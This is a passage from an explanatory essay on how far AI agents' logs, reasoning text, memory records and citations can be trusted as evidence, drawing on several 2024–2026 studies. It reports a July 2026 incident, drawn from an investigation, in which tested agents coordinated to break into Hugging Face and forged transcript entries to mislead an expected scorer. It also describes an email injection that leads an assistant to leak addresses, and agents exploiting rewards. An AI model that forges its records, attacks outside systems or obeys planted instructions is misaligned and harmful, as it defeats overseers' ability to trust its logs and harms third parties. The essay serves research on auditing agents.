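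The check is harder when the model does have tools. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini lists Python and web browsing among the tools the models can use while reasoning. A claim such as "I ran the code" may then be true, so the reader has to look for a matching log entry. If the shop's assistant says it looked up order 4417 and the log contains get_order(4471), the claim is false even though the assistant made a tool call. If the log contains no call, the reader can conclude that the claim is false only if the log is complete.

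### What the records of the July 2026 incident established

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a particular vulnerability in a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but many of them found a shared place to leave messages.

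Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its original reasoning text.

These records give a fairly firm account of who did what. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. On the morning of 10 July, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials to the board, and by the afternoon of 11 July another was running its own code on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents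 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but the records are not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

To test how complete their data was, the investigators also drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimate that the agents in the dataset produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Most transcripts are missing small parts, so they contain a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, though apparently not much.

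The timing is less exact because the transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed those and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls. Wijk and colleagues also mistook "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage of some project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

The agents themselves caused the most unusual damage to the record. Many of them expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and check that they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They found ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain false entries of this kind.

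All the forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. However, their automated search missed some that they knew about from other evidence, and a really good forgery might leave no evidence. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that they overlooked a forgery that good, because they would then also expect to see some half-successful attempts. A tool-call entry is usually trusted more than the model's own statement because separate software wrote it, but that reason doesn't hold if the agent can interfere with the software.

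### Why the agents attacked

According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seemed mainly motivated by learning how the scorer worked, and less by stealing answers. This is an inference from the reasoning text. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each with every motive it appeared to express:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
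|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Of the same 100 agents, 89 also expressed interest in solutions or other runs, so the 97 does not settle which motive was the main one. The conclusion depends more on a second classification, in which the model assigned each agent one main motive. This was the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or other runs for about 30 per cent. The investigators believe the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they did not have time to check the labels carefully.

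The classifier is a weak point. In a separate search for agents that had considered alerting a person, it returned ten hits, three to six of them genuine. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The same model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that it misled them on purpose, although they did not notice it lying. They had little choice but to use it because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

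The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that they made some judgement calls during drafting partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

There is some reason to take the reasoning text seriously here. The agents put much work into falsifying their recorded actions but seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The reasoning text also explains why the agents kept going for days after working out, within hours, how to compute the flag. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the flag because it did not check how they had got it, but the agents expected a stricter scorer. Their actions alone would not have revealed this mistake.

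A direct test would be to run the same agents again with a note saying that nobody checks the transcripts, and count how many still join the attack. The investigators could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

### Why reasoning text is weaker evidence than an action

The model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its answer, so a log of the reasoning proves only that the model wrote those words. The text becomes part of the model's input for later tokens, so it can affect what follows, but measuring how much requires experiments.

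Many providers show their users a summary instead of the original text. Even the report on the July incident contains only thirty original excerpts, a limit OpenAI set to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased the others and marked where they were unsure what the agent's text meant.

Reasoning text may also leave out whatever produced the answer. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, looked for gaps of this kind in search agents, which alternate between reasoning, searching and reading the results before they answer. They scored three points in each run:

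- Does the search query follow from the reasoning just before it? A language model acts as judge, and a smaller model trained to recognise when one text implies another gives a second opinion.
- Does the reasoning after a search use the documents that came back? A language model judges this as well.
- Does the answer follow from the last block of reasoning? The main test is whether the answer's wording appears there.

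The next table gives results for four agents, each with about seven billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. All figures are percentages. The second and third columns come from the language model judge.

| Agent | Correct answers | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses documents | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
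| Search-R1 | 43 | 82 | 56 | 77 |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for correct format | 44 | 83 | 24 | 12 |
| ReSearch | 41 | 81 | 59 | 91 |
| DeSA | 42 | 26 | 16 | 49 |

The agents are almost equally accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well their written steps fit together. Zhou and colleagues state that all the agents they tested do well on the link between reasoning and query, but DeSA's 26 per cent is inconsistent with this claim.

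The second row is the most informative. This agent often received documents and started the next search without discussing them, and it tended to continue until it had used up its searches and had to answer. It was right as often as the original Search-R1, but in 88 per cent of cases its answer did not appear in the reasoning just before it. On a set of simpler questions, the agent answered 49 per cent correctly, and its answer appeared in the preceding reasoning only 3 per cent of the time. The agent may well have taken its answers from the documents, but a reader could not tell that from its reasoning.

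The scores depend heavily on the method. When the smaller model judged whether Search-R1's last reasoning implied its answer, the score on HotpotQA fell from 77 to 46 per cent. Zhou and colleagues prefer searching for matching words, because the smaller model often rejected short answers that were consistent with the reasoning.

They then tried to train the problem away. Their method, VERITAS, rewards an agent for a correct answer and adds smaller rewards for consistency:

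R = R_correct + 0.05 · R_documents + 0.02 · R_answer

R_documents rewards reasoning that uses the retrieved documents, and R_answer rewards an answer that appears in the reasoning. With these rewards, Search-R1's average score for using the documents rose from 61 to 69 per cent across seven sets of questions. The share of answers that appeared in the reasoning rose from 81 to 87 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43.1 to 44.5 per cent. The same model graded the use of documents during and after training, so part of the gain in that score may reflect this grader's biases.

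The researchers saw a version of this problem in a variant without R_answer. Applying the documents reward in full from the start, rather than phasing it in, raised the documents score from 70 to 77 per cent but lowered accuracy from 44.7 to 43.3 per cent. They concluded that the agent had learned to exploit the reward.

Zhou and colleagues call these scores "faithfulness", but the scores measure whether texts agree with one another. An agent that had learned the answer in training could get a perfect score for quoting a page that had no effect on its answer. A low score is easier to interpret, because if the answer is absent from the reasoning, the reasoning cannot fully explain where the answer came from. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies that tested influence directly, by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed.

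### Computing which part of a run drove an action

The same kind of test can cover a whole run, including memories, tool results and the agent's own reasoning. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a customer service agent that issues a refund when the customer has only asked about a late parcel. No error message appears, and the customer may be pleased. The paper attributes the refund to a memory the agent had retrieved of good ratings after earlier refunds.

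The method first divides the run into components C_1, C_2 and so on, such as a user message, a retrieved memory, a thought or a tool result. It then gives the model the run one component at a time and calculates how probable the recorded action a is at each point. A component's score is the gain it brings:

g_i = log p(a | C_1 … C_i) − log p(a | C_1 … C_{i−1})

Suppose the refund has a probability of 0.01 after the customer's message, 0.40 once the memory is included and 0.44 after the parcel's status arrives. The memory raises the natural log of the probability by 3.7 and the status raises it by about 0.1, so the memory is the most likely cause of the refund.

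The second stage looks for the sentence responsible. For each sentence s in a high-scoring component, Qian and colleagues calculate two quantities, where C is the run up to and including that component:

Drop(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C)

Drop is large if removing the sentence makes the action less likely. Hold is high if the sentence alone makes the action likely. The final score is their sum. The log p(a | C) terms cancel, leaving log p(a | s) − log p(a | C without s), which compares the action's log probability given only the sentence with its log probability given everything except the sentence.

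Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they constructed with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model. In one run, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The top-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user had ignored the assistant's advice, bought an expensive laptop and earned $800 with its help. In another run, an assistant reads an email containing hidden instructions and sends private address data to a stranger. The method picked out the email and, within it, the sentence telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions.

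The researchers scored the method against the sentences that all five human annotators had marked as most likely to have contributed to each action. The method ranked one of these sentences first in 94 per cent of cases. Deleting each sentence in turn did so in 81 per cent, as did ContextCite, which deletes many random combinations of sentences and fits a linear model to the effects. These percentages would fit 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases.

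The human labels also test whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is correct, because the five people judged which sentences looked responsible. If an odd detail that no reader would suspect had caused the output, a method that correctly identified it would score lower.

The gains in the first stage also need careful interpretation. If a memory and a tool result both state that a parcel is late, whichever comes first gets most of the credit. A memory may also have its effect mainly by prompting a later thought, such as "a refund would please this customer". The thought then gets a high score and the memory may get a low one, although the agent would not have written the thought without the memory. In the chair example, the assistant's own response to the laptop story also scored highly.

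An engineer cannot infer from a high score what the agent would have done without that part of the input. Removing a sentence might clearly lower the probability of a refund, from 0.99 to 0.60, yet a refund would still be the most likely action. To find out what else the agent might do, the engineer would have to let it continue from the changed input several times. Rerunning the agent and computing the scores both require the original model, and the scores also require access to its probabilities, which an outside investigator often does not have.

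## Tracing errors through a long-term memory store

Qian and colleagues traced an unwanted refund to a note in the agent's memory but did not trace the error further back. The agent wrote that note in an earlier session and may have changed it since, so a wrong answer can come from a step that ran months earlier.

Suppose the online shop's assistant keeps notes about its customers. This example is invented:

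| Date | Conversation | Note in the memory store |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | "Please always leave my parcels with the neighbour at number 12." | "Wants parcels left with the neighbour at number 12." |
| 3 March | "The sofa can go to my office, just this once." | "Wants deliveries sent to the office." |
| 20 June | "Where will my new order go?" The assistant answers: "To your office." | No change |

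Nothing in the June log looks wrong. The search returned the only note about deliveries, and the model repeated it accurately. The error came from rewriting the note in March, and nobody noticed it because no question about deliveries came up until June.

*MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind in Mem0, an open-source memory system. Mem0 uses a language model to extract short facts from messages and to decide whether to add, change or delete a stored fact. In one case, it had stored that a user called Dave went to a car show "last weekend". When Dave later mentioned a different show, Mem0 changed the note to "last Friday", merging the two visits into one. In another case, Mem0 changed a note that a user had a new tennis racket from a shop downtown into one about improving their game with a new racket. The new note was true but left out the shop, so Mem0 could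 no longer answer a question about where the racket came from.

### Recording how a note changes

To follow a note through its changes, Deng and colleagues record a run as a provenance graph. Its nodes are variables, such as a message, a stored note or a prompt, and operations, such as a search or a model call. In simplified form, the graph for the delivery example is:

```
January message → [extract] → note, version 1
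note, version 1 + March message → [update] → note, version 2
note, version 2 + June question → [retrieve] → prompt
prompt → [answer] → "To your office."
```

The graph keeps both versions of the note, so a reader can compare the note before and after the March update. Someone who looked only at the store in June would find version 2 and have no reason to doubt it.

A Python package called smartcomment builds the graph. A developer adds statements to the memory system's code at chosen points, and each statement records an operation, its data or a link between them. For example, two statements in Mem0's delete function link the deleted note to a "DELETED" marker, so the graph still has a record of the note. This is more reliable than AGENTTRAILS's method of rebuilding links from an old log by matching strings, because the links are recorded as the program runs.

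However, the graph is only as complete as the developer's statements, and the developer also decides what counts as one operation. EverMemOS, another memory system, searches its notes, asks a language model whether the results are sufficient and may then search again. Deng and colleagues recorded all this as a single operation because it is often unclear which step is at fault when a note is missing.

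### The earliest decisive faulty operation

In a graph with thousands of nodes, several operations may have gone wrong. Deng and colleagues look for the one they call the earliest decisive faulty operation, and define it as follows:

1. An operation o is a candidate if it is faulty and every operation upstream of it in the graph worked correctly.
2. For each candidate, imagine a corrected run, G^(o,*). In this run, o produces the correct output, and every operation downstream of o works perfectly.
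3. The candidate is decisive if the imagined run gives the right answer. Z is 1 for a run with a wrong answer and 0 for a run with a right one, so the condition is Z(G^(o,*)) = 0.
4. If several operations are decisive, choose the one that ran first.

With D(G) for the set of decisive operations and t_o for the time at which o ran, this gives:

o* = arg min t_o, over all o in D(G)

In the delivery example, the January extraction was correct and the March update was faulty. If the update had kept the standing instruction and every later step had worked perfectly, the assistant would have answered "number 12". The March update is therefore o*. The June steps are not candidates because they correctly handled the note they received.

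### The benchmark

To test whether a program can find o*, Deng and colleagues needed failures with known causes. They ran four memory systems on long conversations from three public datasets, LoCoMo, LongMemEval and RealMem. Language models wrote these conversations, so no real users are involved. The four systems were:

- a long-context system, which keeps the history as one running text of up to 32,000 tokens
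- a RAG system, which stores the original messages in blocks and searches them
- Mem0
- EverMemOS, which also extracts notes but has the more elaborate search.

The runs produced 1,514 errors. Five of the researchers went through shuffled lists of these errors until they had 40 genuine failures for each system, 160 in all. Three people independently labelled each case with the faulty operation and its type: extraction, update, deletion, retrieval or response. A majority vote decided the label, and a group discussion settled cases with no majority.

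To reach those 160 cases, they discarded 67 others because of errors in the dataset and three because of errors by the model that graded the answers. About 30 per cent of the apparent memory errors they examined were thus not errors of the memory system. For example, the dataset gave six as the number of games a man called John had mentioned winning, but its evidence contained only five wins.

The labels are uncertain. In the first round, pairs of annotators disagreed on 3 to 46 per cent of cases. The labelling form also displayed suggestions from a preliminary diagnosis program, which may have influenced the annotators. *MemFail* (2026), another study of memory errors, includes an ambiguous case. A woman called Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the system retrieved a note that she does so "only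 during certain visits to places" and answered "maybe". *MemFail* classes this as a retrieval failure because the store contained enough information to recover the hometown condition. One could equally blame the step that wrote such a vague note.

### Following the graph and searching the log

The MemTrace program is a language model with tools for exploring the graph. It is given the question and the correct answer, and begins by searching the original messages for those most relevant to both. From each message it moves forward through the graph, checking one operation at a time. If an operation handled the needed information correctly, the model adds that operation's outputs to a list to inspect next. It always takes the earliest item on the list, and it stops when it finds the fault or reaches 200 steps.

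A variant without the links turns each operation into a block of text containing the operation's name, inputs and outputs, sorts the blocks by time, and lets the model search them for words or patterns. Deng and colleagues compared both versions with a simpler method in which the model reads the whole log at once. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-5.4 identified the faulty operation and the average cost per case.

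| | Reading the log | Following the graph | Searching the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | 0 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| RAG | 52.5 | 65.8 | 87.5 |
| Mem0 | 5.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |
| EverMemOS | 17.5 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
| All systems | 18.75 | 38.13 | 46.25 |
| Tokens per case | 1.17 million | 1.88 million | 0.30 million |
| Minutes per case | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

Although the graph is the paper's main idea, searching without its links was the most accurate method overall and used about a sixth as many tokens as following them. But the average depends on where each system's faults lie. The RAG system stores messages unchanged, so faults can only occur when it searches for messages or answers. In Mem0 and the long-context system, more faults occur while the system is building or updating its memory, and following the links works better there. Deng and colleagues observed that the searching model often looks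 for words from the correct answer and goes straight to the last few operations, which helps only if the fault is there.

The logs run to more than a million tokens, but the researchers kept only the last 600,000, which removed many of the early faults. The 18.75 per cent figure for reading the log is therefore not a fair measure of what a model can do with a complete log.

For EverMemOS, following the graph identified the right type of error in 55 per cent of cases but the right operation in only 7.5 per cent, so a developer would often know that retrieval had failed without knowing where. The choice of model also matters a great deal, as none of the three methods found the faulty operation in more than 15 per cent of cases with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

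### Repairing the prompts

Diagnoses that are wrong more than half the time can still be useful if a developer collects many of them. Deng and colleagues tested this on the three prompts that control how Mem0 extracts facts, updates notes and answers questions. They ran Mem0 on a LoCoMo conversation, diagnosed the failures, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the prompts for the operations at fault. After three rounds, each with a new conversation, Mem0's score on seven other conversations had risen from 59.08 to 66.70 per cent.

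They then repeated the procedure without the diagnosis, and the score fell to 44.73 per cent. This comparison favours MemTrace because, without a diagnosis, GPT-5.4 received only the answering stage of each failure but had to rewrite the prompts for all three stages. MemTrace also received the messages that contained the needed evidence and a description of how Mem0 works. A more informative test would have given GPT-5.4 an extraction or update step chosen at random.

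The gain shows that the diagnoses contain useful information about Mem0's typical weaknesses, but not that any particular diagnosis was right. A better update prompt helps with many failures, including some that MemTrace attributed to the wrong step.

### A corrected run that nobody runs

The definition of o* is causal because it depends on what would have happened if one operation had worked. But neither the annotators nor MemTrace tested this by changing an operation and running the system again. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with untested human judgement about where the fault lay.

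Deng and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, rerunning the system takes a lot of work. To test the March update, an engineer would have to correct the note, restore the store to its state in March and reprocess every later message, then repeat this for every other suspected cause. Second, later steps can introduce separate errors. If the corrected note reached the June prompt and the model misread it, the answer would still be wrong, and the test would wrongly rule out the March update as the cause. Assuming that later steps work perfectly avoids this problem.

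That is useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix, but less useful to a customer who asks whether she would have received the right answer, because that depends on how the real, imperfect later steps would have behaved.

The assumption can also lead to blaming the wrong error. Suppose the March update was fine, but in February the assistant misspelled the customer's name in another note. In June, the search returns both notes, and the model misreads the one about deliveries. Nothing upstream of the misspelling is wrong. In the imagined run, the name is correct and all later steps are perfect, including the June answer, so the customer gets the right address. Taken literally, the formula therefore attributes the wrong answer to the misspelling. The annotators' guidelines avoid this because their error types refer to the loss of information that the question needs, but that approach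 relies on a person's judgement of relevance, and the imagined run adds little.

There may also be no single o*. If two independent faults each spoil the answer, correcting only one of them leaves it wrong. Deng and colleagues outline an extension that would search for the smallest set of faults that, corrected together, fix the answer, but they have not built it.

MemTrace also depends on the correct answer, which a company often lacks when it investigates a complaint. Deng and colleagues measured the effect of lacking it only for the initial search. The search found 70 per cent of the messages containing the needed evidence when given the question and the correct answer, 62 per cent when given the question and the system's own wrong answer, and 60 per cent when given the question alone. The harm to the final diagnosis is unknown but probably greater than these figures suggest, because the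 model also uses the correct answer to judge each operation and to choose its search words.

### Making the correction and running it

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) carried out the kind of intervention that is only hypothetical in MemTrace. They divided the work of an assistant that remembers both text and images into four stages: writing a note, updating it, retrieving it and answering. A version with a small model answered 467 of 1,711 questions incorrectly. For each wrong answer, they replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct output and checked whether the final answer became right.

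The test identified a source for 394 of the failures and found none for the other 73. Of the 394, 34 per cent began in retrieval, 18 per cent in writing, 10 per cent in updating and 38 per cent at the answering stage. Finding the faulty stage is easier than finding a faulty operation among the thousands in a MemTrace graph, but the result is based on answers that actually changed.

Even a real rerun can mislead, because a language model may give a different answer by chance. Jiang and colleagues measured this with planted errors. They altered a stored fact, let the assistant continue to the end of the conversation and asked a question that depended on the fact. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same note without changing its content. They also planted retrieval errors by changing which notes the model received. Of the 267 answers that were wrong after a planted error, 209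 became right when the researchers undid the error, and three stayed wrong. The other 55, about a fifth, were chance changes or also occurred in the control. An engineer who made one change and ran the system once could easily have blamed the planted error for those 55 too.

When a note held a false value and no other record held the true one, the assistant answered wrongly in 71 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent in the control. When another note or image still contained the true value, the figures were 12 and 2 per cent. In 97 per cent of the wrong answers that followed a planted false value, the assistant quoted the altered note as its evidence. The customer's June answer would look equally well supported by a note.

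Checking an answer against the store often fails. When Jiang and colleagues had the assistant diagnose itself without the correct answer, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases with a false value. When they told it that its answer was wrong and gave it up to five attempts, it named the right stage at least once in 67 per cent of 247 planted failures, a modest result given that there were only four stages to choose from. When the assistant checked all 1,711 of its answers without such help, it corrected 94 and made 44 correct answers wrong.

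Errors can also arise at the answering stage, when a correct and available note has no effect on the output. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gave 16 systems the same 1,000 user preferences and tested each preference twice, once with a direct question, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies, and once with a task in which it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. Even the best system acted on no more than about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16 per cent with the whole history in its prompt and on 55 per cent with Mem0. The version without Mem0 did not rely on a search, so the model had the information and did not use it. A log entry showing that a memory was in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the memory shaped the answer.

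### Lessons and the runs behind them

An investigator can check a note about a delivery address against the customer's original message. Many agents also store lessons from their own earlier tasks, and these are harder to check. A run usually ends with a single label, success or failure. That label doesn't show which actions caused the result, so the model's lesson is a guess about the cause, but a later agent treats it as an established fact.

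*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household. An existing memory method had produced the rule that the task of looking at an object under a lamp is complete once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. In one of the runs used to derive this rule, the lamp was on and a pencil lay next to it from the fourth turn, but the task ended only at the eighth, when the agent picked up the pencil. A later agent followed the rule, switched on a lamp beside a vase and declared the task done. It failed, although it had solved the same task without any memory.

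To find out how common this is, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one:

| Apparent cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| A sound lesson, applied to the wrong kind of task | 41 |
| A sound lesson, misread or stretched | 45 |
| The agent missed a better lesson | 28 |
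| No link to memory | 171 |

The judging model attributed 52 per cent of the failures to a lesson that the agent followed. It looked for reasoning that mentioned a lesson or actions that followed the lesson's steps. Lee and colleagues accept that such labels do not establish what caused the outcome, and they did not test the attributions by removing the suspected lesson and running the task again.

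WikiTrace, the proposed remedy, stores each past run unchanged, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and the environment's replies. It adds a summary of why the run seems to have succeeded or failed, and up to three short lessons that link to both the summary and the run. A new agent starts with all the lessons and instructions to open the original run when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, or when an action fails. The recorded actions and replies do not contain the guesses about causes found in the summary and lessons.

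Lee and colleagues tested this on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service. The main comparison was with an agent that had the same lessons but could not open the runs.

| | No memory | Lessons only | Lessons with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Failures on tasks the agent usually solves without memory | 9.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

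The 9.7 per cent comes from running the agent again without memory, so it measures chance. Both kinds of memory did better than that on average, and the links reduced failures further. The links cost only about 17 per cent more per task than lessons alone.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from reading the original runs. The agent with links was also told to question its lessons. In the three simulated text worlds, it beat the lessons-only agent by 0.6 to 12.4 points even in runs where it never opened a source, and it reported using fewer lessons. A warning that lessons may be wrong might produce part of the gain by itself. The agent's lead was 1.6 to 4.7 points larger in runs where it opened a source, but it chose when to look, so those runs may differ in other ways.

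Lessons from failed runs show the trade-off most clearly. On two of the benchmarks, agents scored higher with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone. Without links to the original runs, however, lessons from failures also made the agent fail the most tasks that it could already solve, 9.3 per cent in a Minecraft crafting benchmark. Adding links lowered this to 7.1 per cent. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent with lessons alone followed the wrong advice, while the agent with links opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked and completed the task.

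All of these experiments used small memories, built from at most 54 runs per benchmark, so every lesson fitted into the agent's first message. An agent with years of experience would have to search for the relevant lessons. It could miss the one it needed, and then it would have no chance to check that lesson's source.

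## Whether a cited passage was used: retrieval with citations

A link from a lesson to the run behind it lets an agent check the lesson. Many RAG systems give their users a similar link, a number after a sentence that points to a retrieved passage. Suppose a customer asks the online shop's assistant whether she can still cancel after paying, and it answers, "Yes, you can cancel until the order ships [1]." The retrieval log for this invented answer could look like this, with the query "cancel order after payment":

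| Place in the prompt | Passage | Similarity | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Customers may cancel an order until it ships." | 0.83 | yes |
| 2 | "You can cancel at any time before your parcel leaves our warehouse." | 0.81 | no |
| 3 | "Refunds reach your bank account within five working days." | 0.64 | no |

This is a good record of the search, and anyone can confirm that passage 1 supports the answer, but it does not show that the model used the passage. The retriever computed the scores before the model received the passages, so 0.83 measures how well the passage fits the query, not its effect on the answer. The model generated the "[1]" the same way it generated the rest of the text. Some models combine retrieved entries with the output by a fixed formula, but in an ordinary RAG system the passages are only text in the prompt, and the model can answer from parametric memory instead.

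### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define what a citation would have to be for a reader to rely on it as an account of where a statement came from. A citation of document a for statement s is faithful if:

- a is one of the documents the system retrieved,
- a supports s, and
- a had a causal effect on s.

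A program can check the first condition against the log. Most earlier research on citations measured the second, often with a model trained to recognise when one text implies another. The third is harder to check because the output may be the same whether or not the condition is met. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model already knew the answer and then looked for a document that supported it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this second case post-rationalization. It can also produce wrong citations, for example to a document about Berlin's nightlife that never mentions that the city is the capital.

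Some systems write the whole answer first and then run a separate search for documents to attach to it, so their citations are post-rationalized by design. In other systems, the model writes the citation markers as part of its answer, and how faithfully these markers reflect the passages it used is an open question.

Wallat and colleagues derive two testable consequences from the third condition. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should either change its statement or get it from another source. If adding irrelevant material to the prompt doesn't change the answer, it shouldn't change the citation either. They tested the second consequence.

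The model was Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and which Cohere trained specifically for RAG. It answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and received five retrieved passages for each one. The researchers took a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and ran the model again. The model should not cite a document that merely contains these words without any relevant facts around them.

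When the phrase was inserted into a random document, the model cited that document for the phrase in 116 of 936 cases (12 per cent). The rate was 57 per cent for retrieved documents that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55 per cent for documents it had already cited for something else.

The paper's abstract uses the highest of these figures to claim that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. This is too strong, because 57 per cent is the rate at which the model cited altered documents in one condition, and those documents were already on the right topic. The test also had no comparison run without the planted phrase, so it could not show how many of the citations the phrase caused.

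### Planting four words, with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added the missing control. Their main version works as follows:

1. The model receives a question and five passages. It must answer in sentences that each end with exactly one citation.
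2. For each cited sentence, a program picks the four consecutive words with the most characters and adds them to the end of a passage the model did not cite. The passage it did cite stays in the prompt.
3. The model answers again. It always chooses the most probable next token, so there is no random variation between runs.
4. A program finds the new sentence that best matches the old one and checks whether it cites the altered passage. To count as a match, the two must share at least 30 per cent of all the different words they contain.
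5. The researchers subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage when nobody has planted any words:

Attr = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

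Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in two other places. One was a passage from an unrelated question, which they swapped in for an uncited one. The other was a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The table shows the percentage of cases with a citation of the altered passage, minus the percentage in the control:

| Questions | Retrieved but uncited passage | Passage from another question | Passage cited for another sentence |
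|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | 14.0 − 0 = 14.0 | 10.8 − 0 = 10.8 | 84.1 − 100 = −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 − 0 = 9.1 | 4.4 − 0 = 4.4 | 78.9 − 100 = −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 − 0 = 14.8 | 8.5 − 0.9 = 7.6 | 82.0 − 100 = −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 − 0 = 2.9 | 2.2 − 0.1 = 2.1 | 89.6 − 100 = −10.4 |

The control in the first column is zero by construction, because removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model then repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage. The second column required a measured control, because a swapped-in passage might attract a citation on its own. It did so in only 17 of 7,625 runs across all the models tested.

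The rates of 79 to 90 per cent in the last column need a control to be interpreted. The model had already cited these passages, and the column includes citations anywhere in the answer, so the rate without planting is 100 per cent. The high rates alone are therefore not evidence of post-rationalization. When only citations attached to the matching sentence are counted, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

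The 14 per cent on NQ is far below the 57 per cent that Wallat and colleagues found with the same kind of passage, and the counting method explains only part of the gap. They looked only at answers in which the old phrase reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan dropped this filter because the four words reappear in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even when nobody plants them. If the filter removed 40 per cent of the cases and none of the moved citations, it would raise 14 per cent to about 23. The remaining difference probably comes from the model, the prompt or the choice of phrase.

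Rates also vary by dataset. The rate is low for RAGTruth, which uses web pages and has longer answers, while the other three sets use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan do not know which of these differences explains the low rate. They summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but the rate for QAMPARI is lower, and the three sets together give 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight.

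### Training for correct answers

Search agents learn to search and answer through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards them mainly for a final answer that matches a reference. An agent that gets better at finding answers might also get better at indicating where it found them. To test this, Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents that other researchers had trained from it. They turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages. The table shows how often, in per cent, a citation moved to a retrieved but previously uncited passage:

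| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
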